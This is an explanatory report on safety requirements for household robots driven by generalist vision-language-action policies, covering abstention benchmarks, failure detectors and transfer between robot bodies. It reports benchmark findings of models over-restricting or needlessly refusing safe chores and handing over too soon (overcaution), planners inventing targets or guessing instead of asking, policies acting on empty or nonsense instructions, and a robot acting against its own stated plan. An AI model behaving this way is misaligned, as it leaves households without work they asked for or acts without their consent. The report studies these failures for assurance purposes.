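# Safety and assurance requirements for household robots built on generalist policies

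## How a household robot turns a request into movement

A household robot does physical chores in a home, such as vacuuming, folding laundry or fetching a cup. A robot vacuum cleaner does one job, using a program that engineers wrote for it. The robots that several companies began to offer to households in 2025 and 2026 instead use one learned model for all their chores. The model takes a spoken or written request and camera images and produces movement. Roboticists call it a generalist policy. A policy is whatever determines a robot's next action from what it senses, and "generalist" means that a single model covers many tasks. The most common kind is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which begins as a model trained on images and text and then learns to output robot actions.

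A household robot's selling point is that it accepts any sentence as a request, but this also makes its safety hard to judge. It has no fixed set of programmes that an inspector could run through in a few days, as they could with a washing machine.

### From "bring me the tea" to the motors

Suppose someone on the sofa says "bring me the tea", and the tea is in a mug on the kitchen counter. Speech recognition turns the words into text, and the model receives that text together with pictures from the robot's cameras and the current position of each joint. What happens next depends on the design. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a good example, the VLA of the same name from the company Physical Intelligence.

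The request is too general to guide movement directly, so a planner first breaks it into steps. In π0.7, the planner is a model with the same architecture as the policy. It takes in the request, the scene and the steps so far, and writes the next step in plain words, such as "pick up the mug". A person can also dictate the steps aloud. An instruction like "open the fridge door" still does not specify how the hand should grip the handle, so a separate image generator produces images of what the cameras should see once the step has succeeded.

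The action policy then takes the words, the drawn picture, the recent camera images and the joint positions, and outputs an "action chunk", a short run of future commands. Each command sets a target for the joints or the hand. The robot often carries out only the first part of the chunk before the model takes in new images and computes another. The component that produces the commands uses flow matching, which starts from random numbers and refines them into a plausible movement. If there are good paths to the left and right of the teapot, flow matching can produce either one rather than their average, which would hit the teapot. Because the starting numbers are random, the same request in the same kitchen can lead to slightly different movements each time, so one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

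The last stage is the low-level controller, which compares each joint's commanded position with its measured position and adjusts the motor current to reduce the difference. It uses ordinary control engineering and has no representation of tea, mugs or people.

Other makers divide the work similarly. The Helix system from Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, uses one model to interpret the scene and the request and a second to turn the result into fast, precise movement, according to Infobae's *La carrera de los robots humanoides se intensifica* (2026).

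The stages run at very different speeds. Very roughly, a planner updates its step between once every few seconds and several times a second, an action policy issues tens to a couple of hundred commands a second, and a motor controller makes about a thousand corrections a second. In some designs, the planning stage is far slower. A model that 1X presented in January 2026 first generates a short video of the task and then converts the video into motion. smartmania.cz's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that the model needs twelve seconds of computing for five seconds of movement.

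These delays matter when a person steps into the robot's path. While the robot works through a chunk of commands, it is acting on old images. If it carries out half a second of commands before looking again, a robot walking at 1.2 metres a second, the top speed Infobae gives for the humanoid Figure 03, travels 60 centimetres between looks. Faster reactions have to come from protective functions, such as a force limit, which are separate from the policy and restrict harm whatever the policy commands.

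### Training, and why there are no rules to read

A VLA learns from several kinds of data. The starting model has already been trained on images and text from the web, from which it learns associations such as the one between "tea" and mugs. Developers then add robot demonstrations, mostly recorded while a person guides a robot through a chore. For π0.7, Ai and colleagues also used video filmed from the viewpoint of people doing chores, and recordings of robots working on their own, including their failures. The demonstrations come from many different robots, so the model learns partly about bodies, or embodiments, other than the one in the customer's home.

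The mix of training data varies by company. News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026) reports that Sunday, a Californian start-up, has people do chores in sensor gloves that match the hands of its robot Memo, then has a fleet of robots in its own offices refine the skill by learning from their mistakes. 1X gets most of its data from internet video and first-person human video. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, says in Xataka's *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X* that the most valued data come from moments when the robot fails and a human operator takes over.

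Training itself has a compact form. For π0.7 the aim is, approximately, to

maximise over θ the average of log π<sub>θ</sub>(a | o, C)

where a is a recorded run of commands, o the recent camera images and joint positions, C the context (the instruction and whatever accompanies it) and θ the model's parameters, about five billion numbers. In words: adjust the parameters until the recorded movements become as probable as possible, given the pictures and the instruction that went with them.

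That expression has no term for harm. A spilled cup affects training only through the recordings and the labels people attach to them. Ai and colleagues label each recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a mark wherever the robot made a mistake, so that they can train on poor examples and still request good performance at run time. But their examples of mistakes, a failed grasp and a wrong step, are errors in the task, and a robot can finish a task without error and still hurt someone. Most developers have less information to work with. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, observe that data collection in the field still concentrates on expert recordings of success, and that recording dangerous situations may itself endanger people and robots.

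In a conventional program, an inspector could find the line of code that stops the arm when a person comes within reach, read it and test it. A finished generalist policy consists of numbers, with no such line and no table of tasks. The training records show which chores people demonstrated, but not the limits of what the robot will attempt, because the makers want it to go beyond those chores. Ai and colleagues report, for instance, that a person could talk π0.7 through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, and they present such recombination of skills as the model's main advance. Every gain of that kind adds behaviour that nobody listed beforehand.

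Some things around the policy are still readable. According to smartmania.cz, 1X blocks cooking on its robot NEO at first and lets owners mark rooms that the robot must not enter. An outsider can check written restrictions like these. Where the planner puts its steps into words, they can also be logged. Such a log is useful but less reliable than it seems, since Sinha and colleagues warn that a robot can produce a sensible plan and then act against it.

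### Home robots in late 2026

NEO has probably had the most attention of these robots. It is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and has a soft body in a knitted suit. 1X charges $20,000 for early access with priority delivery in 2026, or $499 a month for a robot that ships later.

It is unclear whether 1X had delivered NEO to any paying household by autumn 2026. In April 1X (2026) announced full-scale production in Hayward, California, with robots going to its laboratory and to internal home tests, and the first customer shipments planned for later in the year. The company also described its first year's capacity of more than 10,000 robots as sold out, although smartmania.cz points out that these are reservations with a refundable $200 deposit. In October Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* described 1X as still accepting pre-orders.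 Smartmania.cz also reports that the first robots are going to employees and that the first American customers are still waiting. None of these sources reports a delivery to a paying household. One could have gone unreported, but on this evidence NEO's home use had been mainly by 1X's own staff.

1X promises that NEO will have "basic autonomy", which The Robot Report says includes opening doors for guests, fetching items and turning off lights. For anything else, the owner books a session of remote operation, in which a 1X employee controls the robot from elsewhere through its cameras. This creates its own privacy problems. Børnich concedes in the Xataka interview that anyone who wants everything to work from the first day will need some remote operation. There is little independent evidence of what NEO can do alone. Smartmania.cz reports that in an early press trial, NEO took more than a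 minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one garment, and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A person controlled it throughout, so the trial shows how well the body and remote controls work but hardly anything about the policy. Vargas (2026) writes in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO has impressive hands but still lacks reliable autonomy.

Sunday has published the most specific figures from homes. In autumn 2026 it placed its wheeled robot, Memo, with 20 households chosen from a waiting list. Over several weeks the robots did 121 folding jobs covering 1,860 items, without remote operation for 99.8% of the working time and without a hardware failure, according to 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*. These are the company's own numbers, and the 99.8% figure does not measure how many jobs were done properly or count harmful events. News Anyway reports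 that, as of July, folding was the only skill Sunday classed as reliable; vacuuming, tidying toys, fastening zips and making coffee were still in training.

Figure designed the 61-kilogram Figure 03 for the home and said in April that it was building one an hour. It has since reported a test in which its robots completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, according to Market Business News. Figure cautions that nobody has solved general humanoid robotics.

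Smaller firms are bringing out cheaper machines. Weave Robotics opened pre-orders in July for Isaac 1, which is meant to fold laundry, make beds and tidy rooms, at $7,999 or $449 a month, according to PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026). Deliveries are due to start in California in autumn 2026, with remote human help for harder cases, according to Bug.hr's *Isaac 1 je robot koji slaže rublje i posprema kuću umjesto vas*. The Nori A3 costs $1,688, and its owners customise it themselves, according to Ghoshal's *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700* (2026). Its maker therefore cannot know at the time of sale what the robot will be doing a year later.

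Other companies are further from putting useful robots in homes. Tesla has delayed customer deliveries of its Optimus humanoid to late 2027. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) lists hands, durability and AI as the reasons. Tuesday Labs is asking $20,000 for Voxel, a small robot with a personality designed by former Pixar animators. The Understanding Robots reporter who attended its presentation saw little if any useful work (*This startup thinks home robots need a personality*).

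The clearest report of robots reaching buyers comes from China. According to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*, PrimeBOT began delivering its Q1 and T1 personal robots in seven cities on 1 October, at prices from 19,999 yuan (about $3,000), and had built 10,000 by early November. The article does not mention which chores the robots do, if any, and production counts don't show whether they do housework usefully or safely. For robots that are built for chores, the record from real homes is short, covers a handful of tasks and comes almost entirely from the makers.

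### Hazard, harm and risk

In machine safety, harm means injury or damage to health, though in a home it makes sense to include injured pets and damaged property. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as the hot tea, the moving arm or the robot's weight. Risk combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is. A full mug on a high shelf is a hazard, but it poses almost no risk in an empty house. The risk becomes serious when a robot holds the same mug above a crawling child.

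Sinha and colleagues sort the hazards of generalist robots into three groups. Contextual hazards depend on both the robot's physical state and the situation. Some, such as collisions, falls and excessive force, have been studied by roboticists for decades. Others can be recognised only by knowing what things are for, such as a blanket left on a space heater or peanuts served to someone with an allergy. Misalignment covers behaviour that goes against what people want or accept even though the user meant well. For example, a robot might crush a bag of crisps it was asked to pick up, or sweep rubbish under the rug. The third group, adversarial actors, covers anyone who misuses the robot or attacks its software, from an owner testing whether it will obey a mildly unsafe request to an intruder who sends it commands.

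Engineers commonly grade three factors to judge how large a risk is. The first is severity, meaning how bad the injury would be, from a bruise to a scald or a crushed finger. The second is exposure, meaning how often and for how long someone is within reach of the hazard. The third is the chance of avoiding harm once something starts to go wrong, which depends on how fast the machine moves, whether people notice, and whether they can get away.

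Homes tend to score badly on exposure and the chance of avoidance. Market Business News notes that BMW put up extra barriers and partitions when it tested Figure's previous humanoid in a car plant, which reduced exposure. Homes don't have such barriers, and the people in them may be asleep, two years old or unable to stand up without help. Some hazards also act late. The blanket may catch fire an hour after the robot has left the room, when no one is watching. This report also uses severity, exposure and the chance of avoidance to compare the limitations discussed below.

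## Abstention: declining, asking and giving up

Sometimes a household robot should abstain, which means withholding or ending an action by declining, asking or handing over to a person. If someone says "bring me the tea" and there are two mugs of tea on the counter, the robot should ask which one they want. If the mug starts to slip halfway across the room, the robot may have to give up the task.

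A robot can fail to abstain when it should, for example by fetching the wrong one of two medicine bottles, or it can abstain needlessly by refusing or querying a good request. Needless abstention can also be unsafe, because a family that gets several pointless questions a day will probably start saying yes to all of them.

### Requests that a robot should not carry out as given

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel et al., 2026) sorts such requests into eight categories. In each, something in the request is missing, unclear, mistaken or impossible, but there is no bad intent. The table gives a household example of each category and the share of such requests on which two planners abstained in the paper's benchmark, RoboAbstention. The planners are Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model that had the best score of the six models in the main comparison, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6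 Preview, Google's model for planning robot tasks.

| Category | Household example | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing referent | "Bring me the scissors", with no scissors in view | 75.2% | 31.7% |
| Ambiguous referent | "Wash the pan", with three pans on the hob | 6.0% | 1.9% |
| Underspecified intent | "Put that over there", with nobody pointing | 20.5% | 2.6% |
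| Subjective intent | "Lay the nicest tablecloth" | 31.8% | 60.3% |
| Physical infeasibility | "Put the roasting tin in the cutlery drawer" | 26.0% | 6.0% |
| Missing capability | "Check whether the milk smells off", for a robot that cannot smell | 44.8% | 19.6% |
| Contradictory instructions | "Clear the table but leave everything on it" | 36.3% | 16.6% |
| False premise | "Close the window", when it is already closed | 28.5% | 7.0% |
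| All instructions | | 39.0% | 16.5% |

To build the benchmark, Yeke and colleagues took 1,250 images from five robotics datasets and had a vision-language model list the objects in each image with their size, colour and state. They used fixed rules to find potential problems in the lists, such as several objects of one kind or an object too big for a container, and templates to turn these into 6,069 instructions. Another model classified the planners' replies as plans or abstentions, matching human labels on 97.5% of a sample of 200. Outsiders can audit this method easily, but an object missing from the original list can still make a label wrong. Only 50 instructions ask for something physically infeasible, so the figures for that category are rough.

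The six planners did best when the object was absent. When several objects fitted the description, they abstained only 2.6% of the time. Instead of abstaining, one of the six, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, chose one plausible target without asking in 964 cases and invented a target that was not in the picture in 430. In another 188, it planned a test that required a sense the robot lacked, such as squeezing an object to find out whether it was soft. If a robot planned to check bath water by touch but could not sense temperature, it would give false reassurance that the water was safe.

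Some of these mistakes would be harmless. A robot that tries to close a closed window wastes a few seconds, and most people would rather it took either of two identical bowls than asked. But guessing between two similar pill bottles could hurt someone. RoboAbstention weights all these cases equally, so its totals measure how often planners abstain and are only a rough guide to how dangerous they are.

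Neither model size nor extra reasoning helped much. The three sizes of GPT-5.4 abstained on between 12.5% and 14.2% of instructions. GPT-5.4 Mini, the middle size, abstained on 14.2% with extra reasoning switched off and on 9.8% at the highest setting. Yeke and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning leads models to construct workarounds.

On a subset of 1,000 instructions, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 abstained on 18.2% with the original prompt and 90.8% with a prompt that explained when to abstain. Adding worked examples raised this to 93.6%. The original prompt was to describe what the model would do to complete the task, and did not mention declining. The improved prompt lists the benchmark's own categories, with an example of each. The increase shows that the planner can recognise most of these problems when instructed to look for them, but it is weaker evidence about how the planner handles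 problems the prompt doesn't cover.

RoboAbstention also contains no valid requests, so a planner that refused everything would score 100%. The prompt that produced the 93.6% score might also make the robot query half of its ordinary chores, and the results would not show it. An inspector would need to know how often the same planner, with the same prompt, abstains needlessly.

### Deciding when to ask

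A robot can ask whenever its planner is unsure, rather than looking for particular kinds of bad request. The hard part is choosing how unsure it must be before it asks. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) sets that limit with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's raw confidence into a set of answers with a known chance of including the right one.

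Suppose someone asks for "the mug". The planner drafts several possible next steps, including "none of these", and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. Beforehand, the developers have run the planner on n calibration requests, for which people had marked the correct step. Each calibration request gets a score:

s = 1 − confidence in the correct step

A high score means that the planner gave the correct step little weight. The developers choose an acceptable error rate ε and sort the scores from smallest to largest. Their threshold q is the score at rank

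⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For each new request, the planner keeps every step whose confidence is at least 1 − q. If exactly one step remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

With 99 calibration requests and an error rate of 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.72, the planner keeps any step with a confidence of at least 0.28. Suppose it gives 0.48 to the blue mug and 0.41 to the white one. The planner keeps both, and the robot asks which one the person meant. If the request was for "the white mug" and the planner gives that step 0.93, the robot fetches it.

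Using the 90th smallest calibration score as the cutoff means the planner keeps the correct step at least 90% of the time, provided the new request comes from the same source as the calibration requests. The new request's score is then equally likely to land at any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90 in 100 chance of landing at or below the cutoff, and whenever it does, the planner keeps the correct step. This holds however poor the planner's raw confidence is, though a poor planner keeps more steps and asks more often.

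The guarantee is an average over requests, so a planner that handled every cushion correctly could meet it while getting every medicine bottle wrong, as long as medicine made up less than a tenth of the calibration requests. Stricter guarantees also need more data. The rank must not exceed n, so n must be at least 1/ε − 1. An error rate of 10% therefore needs at least nine calibration requests, 1% needs 99 and 0.1% needs 999.

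In simulation and on real robots, Ren and colleagues reached the task completion levels they had set while asking for 10–24% less human help than methods without a formal guarantee. They name two limits that matter in a home. The person has to answer faithfully, which a tired parent or a joking child may not do. The calibration covers the planner's choice of step but not errors in perception or in the action policy, so the planner can be rightly confident that the next step is "pick up the kettle" and the robot can still grip it badly.

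The guarantee assumes that the new request and the calibration requests are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. A new home can easily violate this assumption. Its owner may keep sugar in an old coffee tin, speak with an accent missing from the calibration data, or own six mugs where the test kitchens had two. Correct steps then get lower confidence than during calibration, so more of their scores exceed the threshold and the robot excludes the correct step more than 10% of the time. Because the threshold stays the same, the robot gives no sign of this.

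*MOON* (2026) offers some evidence of the effect from a related task, in which a robot or simulated agent follows written directions through a building. It calibrated an alarm to go off falsely in 10% of successful runs, using new routes through buildings from the training data. On a benchmark with unseen buildings, the false alarm rate was 13.0%. On another benchmark, it was 8.0% against an intended 7.5%. These modest increases confirm the direction of the problem, but they don't show how large it would be in a home because they concern false alarms rather than household questions.

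A maker could recalibrate the robot in each home. But to support an error rate of 1%, someone would have to mark the correct step for at least 99 of that household's requests, and repeat this when the household changed. It is also difficult to detect automatically that a home is unfamiliar. Sinha and colleagues point out that when a model has learned from the whole internet, it is hard even to define what lies outside its training data.

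### Starting without a request

A planner that declines a request only helps if the robot then stays still, and vision-language-action models don't do this by themselves. In the usual training data, every demonstration starts with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and some developers also cut out the moments when the robot isn't moving. The data therefore contains no examples of waiting.

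Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, tested six trained policies in a simulated kitchen where ten tasks were possible, such as turning on the stove or putting a bowl on a plate. They ran each policy from 200 starting arrangements with an empty instruction, and counted the robot as holding still if it completed nothing, touched nothing and moved its arm less than 5 centimetres. None of the six ever held still. Five completed one of the kitchen's tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of runs. The sixth, SmolVLA, rarely completed a task, but the first thing it touched was the stove in 198 of the 200 runs.

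The policies also moved when the instruction was "do something" or "xxx". Jang and colleagues gave two versions of Nvidia's GR00T policy requests that no robot could carry out, including "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". Neither version held still in any run, and they completed some other task in 61% and 73% of runs. With a valid instruction, the same two policies did the right task more than 90% of the time, so the wording determined which task the robot did but not whether it started.

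In a home, the equivalent of "xxx" could be half a sentence from the television, or a request that speech recognition has garbled. The obvious remedy is to block all movement when there is no command. That deals with silence, but lets through everything else, so Jang and colleagues tried three further remedies:

- They put "if no task is given do not move" in front of the instruction. This stopped none of the policies. Three of them completed more unrequested tasks than before, and SmolVLA's success on genuine instructions fell from 75.5% to 1.0%.
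- They added a gate outside the policy. It compares the movement the policy proposes for the instruction with the movement it proposes for no instruction at all. If the two are nearly the same, the words made no difference and the arm stays put. This worked for five policies, at the cost of wrongly blocking 0–5% of genuine instructions. For the sixth, π0.5, it blocked 22% of genuine instructions and still let through 34% of the "xxx" runs.
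- They retrained GR00T with 15% of its instructions replaced by blanks, vague phrases or random letters, each paired with staying still. The new versions completed no tasks on such inputs in 1,800 runs, though two of the three often let the arm drift. When a request named an object that wasn't there, they started every time and completed some task in 66–70% of runs.

The added sentence failed, although prompting succeeded in RoboAbstention. A planner can follow a rule about when to act, but these policies treated the rule as part of the task description. Any decision to decline therefore has to be enforced outside the policy, by something that blocks its commands.

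These results come from one simulated kitchen, and the policies had all been trained on its tasks or very similar ones, which may have given them strong habits there. A policy with broader household training might behave differently. None of the tasks was hazardous, and Jang and colleagues did not measure harm. Even so, six failures out of six are reason enough to require a maker to show that its own robot can hold still.

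Meng and Cruz (2026) argue in *Initiation Safety* that a robot needs separate permission for its first social act that is hard to take back, such as greeting someone, reaching for an object in their hand or stepping into their space. A collision check tests whether a movement is safe, and a plan check tests whether the plan is acceptable, but neither covers whether this is the right moment to begin. For example, a robot could move slowly and gently but still reach for someone's plate before they had finished eating.

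One system controls when a humanoid robot speaks first. It estimates ten times a second how open a person seems to contact, based on their gaze, speech, approach and length of stay. The robot may first turn its head and then its body, movements it can easily reverse. It speaks only when the estimate passes a threshold and the person has also given the robot sustained attention. The operator can set how bold or reserved the robot is, and the system logs the margin by which each greeting passed. In a replay of one recorded encounter, a simple threshold would have let the robot speak after about three seconds, while the staged version waited about ten.

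That replay is the only evidence so far. Meng and Cruz propose a study with users but have not run it, and they leave reaching and approaching for later work. People may find the extra seven seconds polite or irritating, depending on whether they wanted help. Separating the two decisions is still useful for household robots, because an outsider can test a gate that is separate from the policy and keeps a log. Jang and colleagues would go further and have the acting model itself output an explicit decision on whether to start. That would be better in principle, since a separate gate may lack the information to determine whether a task is possible in the room, but they present it as a research goal.

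### Noticing a failure partway through

A good request can still go wrong in the doing. A cup slips, or the robot tugs again and again at a drawer that is locked. To catch this, researchers run a failure detector alongside the policy. It computes a number at every moment for how far the run has departed from a successful one, and raises an alarm when the number crosses a threshold. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines the detection time as

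T = the first time t at which s(t) > δ

where s is the detector's number and δ the threshold. If s never exceeds δ, there is no alarm and T is infinite. Lowering δ makes alarms come sooner, but also stops more runs that would have succeeded.

*ReAP* (2026) distinguishes detectors that measure uncertainty in the policy's actions from those that learn from recordings of successes and failures. One simple way to measure uncertainty is to run the policy several times on the same camera image and compare the movements it proposes. A wide spread suggests that the policy is uncertain, though it can also occur harmlessly when several paths are equally good.

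A learned detector can use more information. The one in *SAFE* (2025) estimates how likely a run is to fail from the policy's internal features, the numbers that the network computes between receiving an image and producing an action. Its developers trained it on successful and failed runs and tested it on tasks not seen in training, with three policies, in simulation and on real robots. *SAFE* found that the features carry signs of failure that are common to different tasks, which matters for a generalist robot because nobody can train a separate detector for every chore. As *SAFECAST* (2026) explains, SAFE sets its threshold by conformal prediction and varies it over the course of a run. It therefore has the same weakness in a new home as the planner's threshold, and SAFECAST's developers designed their successor to cope better with such changes.

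Different signals detect different failures. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two scores that take little computation. One is more accurate, while the other gives earlier warnings and works better when the policy gets stuck repeating an action or falls back on movements that don't fit the scene. Only the combination was reliable across tasks.

*OGAM* (2026) detects failures by monitoring which objects in the image the policy gives weight to as it acts. To cause failures, the test reworded the instructions given to four policies. All four succeeded on the ten original wordings, but with paraphrases success fell to 92% for π0.5 and 48% for an older policy, OpenVLA. The detector caught 87–100% of the failures and wrongly stopped 3–5% of the successful runs. The median alarm time was 5 to 12 seconds, depending on the policy.

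Those rates are encouraging but rest on few failures. For one policy, the 87% means the detector caught 13 of 15 failures, which is consistent with a true rate from about 62% to 96%. The researchers caution that their false-stop rates do not establish a bound. The stop times also leave out the failures that the detector missed. ReAP's measure of warning time is harder to inflate, because it counts a missed failure as if the alarm came at the end.

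The warning times limit what such a detector can do for safety. A warning that takes ten seconds is soon enough to stop a failing attempt at a drawer task, but far too late once a mug of hot tea has begun to tip. Protective functions and the way the robot carries the mug still have to prevent the scald.

MOON's alarms did much worse in the navigation tests, missing 43.7% of failures on one benchmark and, going by the published counts, about 54% on the other. Alarms typically came 13 to 21 small movements after the robot had left its route.

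The response to an alarm also has to help. In MOON, an alarm makes the system clear its memory of the route so far and attempt a recovery. Among runs on the first benchmark that set off an alarm, this response rescued 43.7% of those that would otherwise have failed, but caused failure in 44.7% of those that would otherwise have succeeded. The system still gained overall, because most alarms occurred in runs that would have failed. A slightly worse detector or a more disruptive response might have eliminated that gain. *RESCUE* (2026) accordingly recommends judging a detector together with the intervention it triggers. For a household robot, that means testing the alarm along with the stop that follows it, including what happens to whatever the robot is holding.

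A more basic gap is that these detectors predict only whether the robot will fail at its task, not whether it will cause harm. If a robot completes its task by spreading a blanket over a space heater, it creates a fire hazard that a detector trained only on task outcomes has no basis for flagging.

### The cost of asking

Suppose that a household makes 100 requests, of which the robot should decline or query five. Suppose also that the robot catches 94% of those five, which is about the best RoboAbstention result, and needlessly queries 10% of the other 95. The 5 and the 10% are assumptions chosen for illustration. The robot then asks

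5 × 0.94 + 95 × 0.10 = 4.7 + 9.5 = 14.2 questions

of which 9.5, or two thirds, are needless. At 30 requests a day, the household gets about four questions daily, roughly three of them pointless, and the robot wrongly goes ahead about once every eleven days.

The proportion of needless questions rises as requests that need one get rarer. If only one request in 100 needs a question, the same robot asks about 11 questions, and nine out of ten are needless. A household that gives clear instructions would have the least reason to take the robot's questions seriously. This also weakens the guarantee from conformal prediction, which depends on people answering properly. Sending the questions to a remote operator spares the family from answering them, but Sinha and colleagues warn that too much deferral can overwhelm operators and slow the robot down.

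*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures both kinds of mistake. Its benchmark has 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of images, set in homes, workplaces, industrial sites and public places. For each task, a model must choose whether to proceed, refuse, ask for missing information or proceed with explicit precautions. In the image-sequence tasks, it can also recover from a failure by itself or hand over to a person. The model gets credit only if it picks the right response, identifies the danger and proposes a workable next action.

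The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, got everything right in 56.1% of the single-image tasks and 61.5% of the sequences. It proceeded when it should have intervened in only 4.6% of cases with single images and 3.4% with sequences. But it restricted 49.2% of the safe single-image tasks and 42.1% of the safe sequences. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra restricted 41.7% and 26.3%. These figures include tasks the model would have done with unnecessary precautions, so they don't mean that the robot would have refused or asked nearly half the time, but a robot that restricted that many safe chores would still be exhausting to live with.

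This is almost the opposite of what Yeke and colleagues found, and newer models are only part of the explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same generation as the model that abstained on 39.0% of RoboAbstention, restricted 75.4% of the safe single-image tasks. The prompts also differ. RoboAbstention's standard prompt instructs the model to complete the task, whereas in EmbodiSafety the model chooses from several responses, only one of which is to proceed. How often a planner abstains thus seems to depend heavily on how its prompt is worded. A maker's test results apply to the exact prompt in the robot it sells, and a small edit to that prompt after sale could change them.

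EmbodiSafety's sequences also cover the decision to give up. A robot that has knocked over an empty plastic cup can pick it up, while one that has broken a glass near a toddler should call someone. Claude Opus 5.5 handed over to a person in 22.2% of the cases where it could have recovered by itself. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a smaller open model, tried to recover in 84.9% of the cases that needed a person.

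Cui and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on examples of safe decisions, drawn from a set of 40,000. The model stopped attempting recoveries that needed a person, and its overall score on the sequences rose by 14.3 percentage points. But it also became too cautious, which was not apparent from the overall score. It now restricted 71.9% of the safe sequences, and its rate of premature handover, in which it gave up on mistakes it could have fixed, rose from 7.1% to 55.6%.

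A model that decides to take precautions can also choose inadequate ones. When GPT-6 Astra correctly judged that the task in a sequence needed precautions and correctly named the danger, its proposed handling was inadequate 27.1% of the time. All these figures come from tests on artificially generated images, with no robot carrying out the decisions, and a language model did part of the scoring. They are better evidence of the models' tendencies than of how often a robot would make mistakes in a real kitchen.

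A single threshold for all requests makes little sense, because some wrong actions do far more damage than others. The robot should ask when the chance of a wrong action, multiplied by the damage it would do, outweighs the nuisance of the question. If fetching the wrong mug is twice as annoying as a question, the robot should ask only when it is more likely to be wrong than right. If pouring bleach into the wrong bucket is a thousand times worse than a question, it should ask even when the chance of error is just over 0.1%. Conformal prediction would need at least 999 calibration requests to support an error rate that low, and strictly they should come from the same home. For the few actions that could do serious damage, a fixed rule that the robot always asks is easier to justify and much easier for an inspector to check.

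## Embodiment mismatch: policies trained on other bodies

A robot can cause damage while carrying out a reasonable request because its policy learned the chore with a different body. Recordings from any one robot are scarce, so developers train on data from many robots and rely on the skills transferring to the one they sell. The skills often do transfer, at least partly, but evidence that a policy is safe on one robot is harder to apply to another because forces, speeds and blind spots depend on the body.

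### How one policy learns from many bodies

A command for an arm with seven joints and a gripper consists of eight numbers. Two such arms need sixteen, and a humanoid may need several dozen. Developers need a common format to train one network on all of them.

The simplest method is padding, in which developers make every command as long as the longest one by filling the unused places with zeros. The network then has to learn that the fifth number may bend a wrist on one robot and an elbow on another. A shared format avoids this by specifying how far the hand should move, how it should turn, and whether it should open or close, rather than how each joint should move. Software on each robot then calculates the joint angles that put the hand there, which is called inverse kinematics.

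*LAP* (Zha, Hancock et al., 2026) turns the robot hand's movements into phrases such as "move forward 5 cm". The vision-language model inside the policy learns to predict these phrases, while a smaller network attached to it learns to output the actual commands. "Forward" means the same for every arm, and the word already appeared many times in the ordinary text used to train the model.

A policy can also receive information about the body it controls. The prompt for π0.7 specifies whether the robot takes commands as joint positions or hand positions. Another policy, X-VLA, receives a learned code for each type of robot, but a robot missing from the training data has no code of its own. Neither input specifies how heavy the robot is, how strong its motors are or how well its fingers grip.

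Video of people contains no robot commands. One solution is to track the person's hand and treat its path as if a robot hand had made it. Sunday's sensor gloves do this with less guesswork because they match the hands of its robot. Another solution is to train the model only to predict what the video will show next. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) tried this with the two-armed AgiBot robot. After training on 10 to 20 minutes of video, the robot's average progress on unfamiliar tasks rose from 38.3% to 55.4% with video of a different two-armed robot, and by less with video of people. But video doesn't record force, so a film of someone wiping a table barely shows how hard they press.

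Training on many datasets also doesn't guarantee a wide range of bodies. Zha and colleagues trained on more than a dozen datasets, but 85% of the samples came from one, DROID, which uses a standard arm and camera arrangement.

### Where bodies differ

Reach and hand shape are the most visible differences. Ando points out in *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics* that "grasp" means something physically different for a suction gripper, a two-finger gripper and a humanlike hand. If a robot's policy was trained on a longer arm, the robot may run out of reach when a casserole dish is only halfway onto a shelf, and then let go.

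Camera position matters because a policy learns to judge distances from particular viewpoints. When *VersaCamVLA* (2026) moved the cameras in a simulated benchmark, the success rate of the policy π0.5 fell by 16 percentage points, while that of a policy designed for varying camera arrangements fell by 0.81 points. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested two policies on a real robot, using camera positions absent from their training. In a task with headphones and a stand, the first policy succeeded in 5 of 30 trials. The second, trained to move consistently across views, succeeded in 14 of 30. It succeeded in all 30 trials with a laptop lid, which is larger and easier to see, but thin objects and uncertain depth remained difficult. In a kitchen, a similar error in judging depth could make a robot set down a wine glass just beyond the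 edge of the counter.

The policies of Zha and colleagues and of Ai and colleagues take in camera images and the arm's position, but no force or touch readings. With those inputs alone, a drawer that sticks can look the same as a drawer with a child's fingers in it. It is also dangerous to install a policy trained with touch sensors on a hand without them. Suppose the policy learned to stop squeezing when its sensors detect contact. If padding fills the missing readings with zeros, the policy receives the same input as if it were holding nothing, and may go on squeezing a paper cup or someone's hand.

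Robots differ in motor strength and in compliance, which is how far an arm gives way when something pushes back. Weak motors may let a pan of soup sag as the arm stretches out. People guiding a compliant arm can wipe a table well by aiming slightly below its surface, because the arm gives way, but a stiff arm aimed the same way could crack a glass hob.

Weight and balance matter most for robots that walk. An arm bolted to a table cannot topple, so its recordings contain no examples of leaning back against a load. If a humanoid lifts a full laundry basket the way such an arm would, the weight may pull the robot over onto anyone standing in front of it. A separate balance controller can prevent this, but only for loads within its limits.

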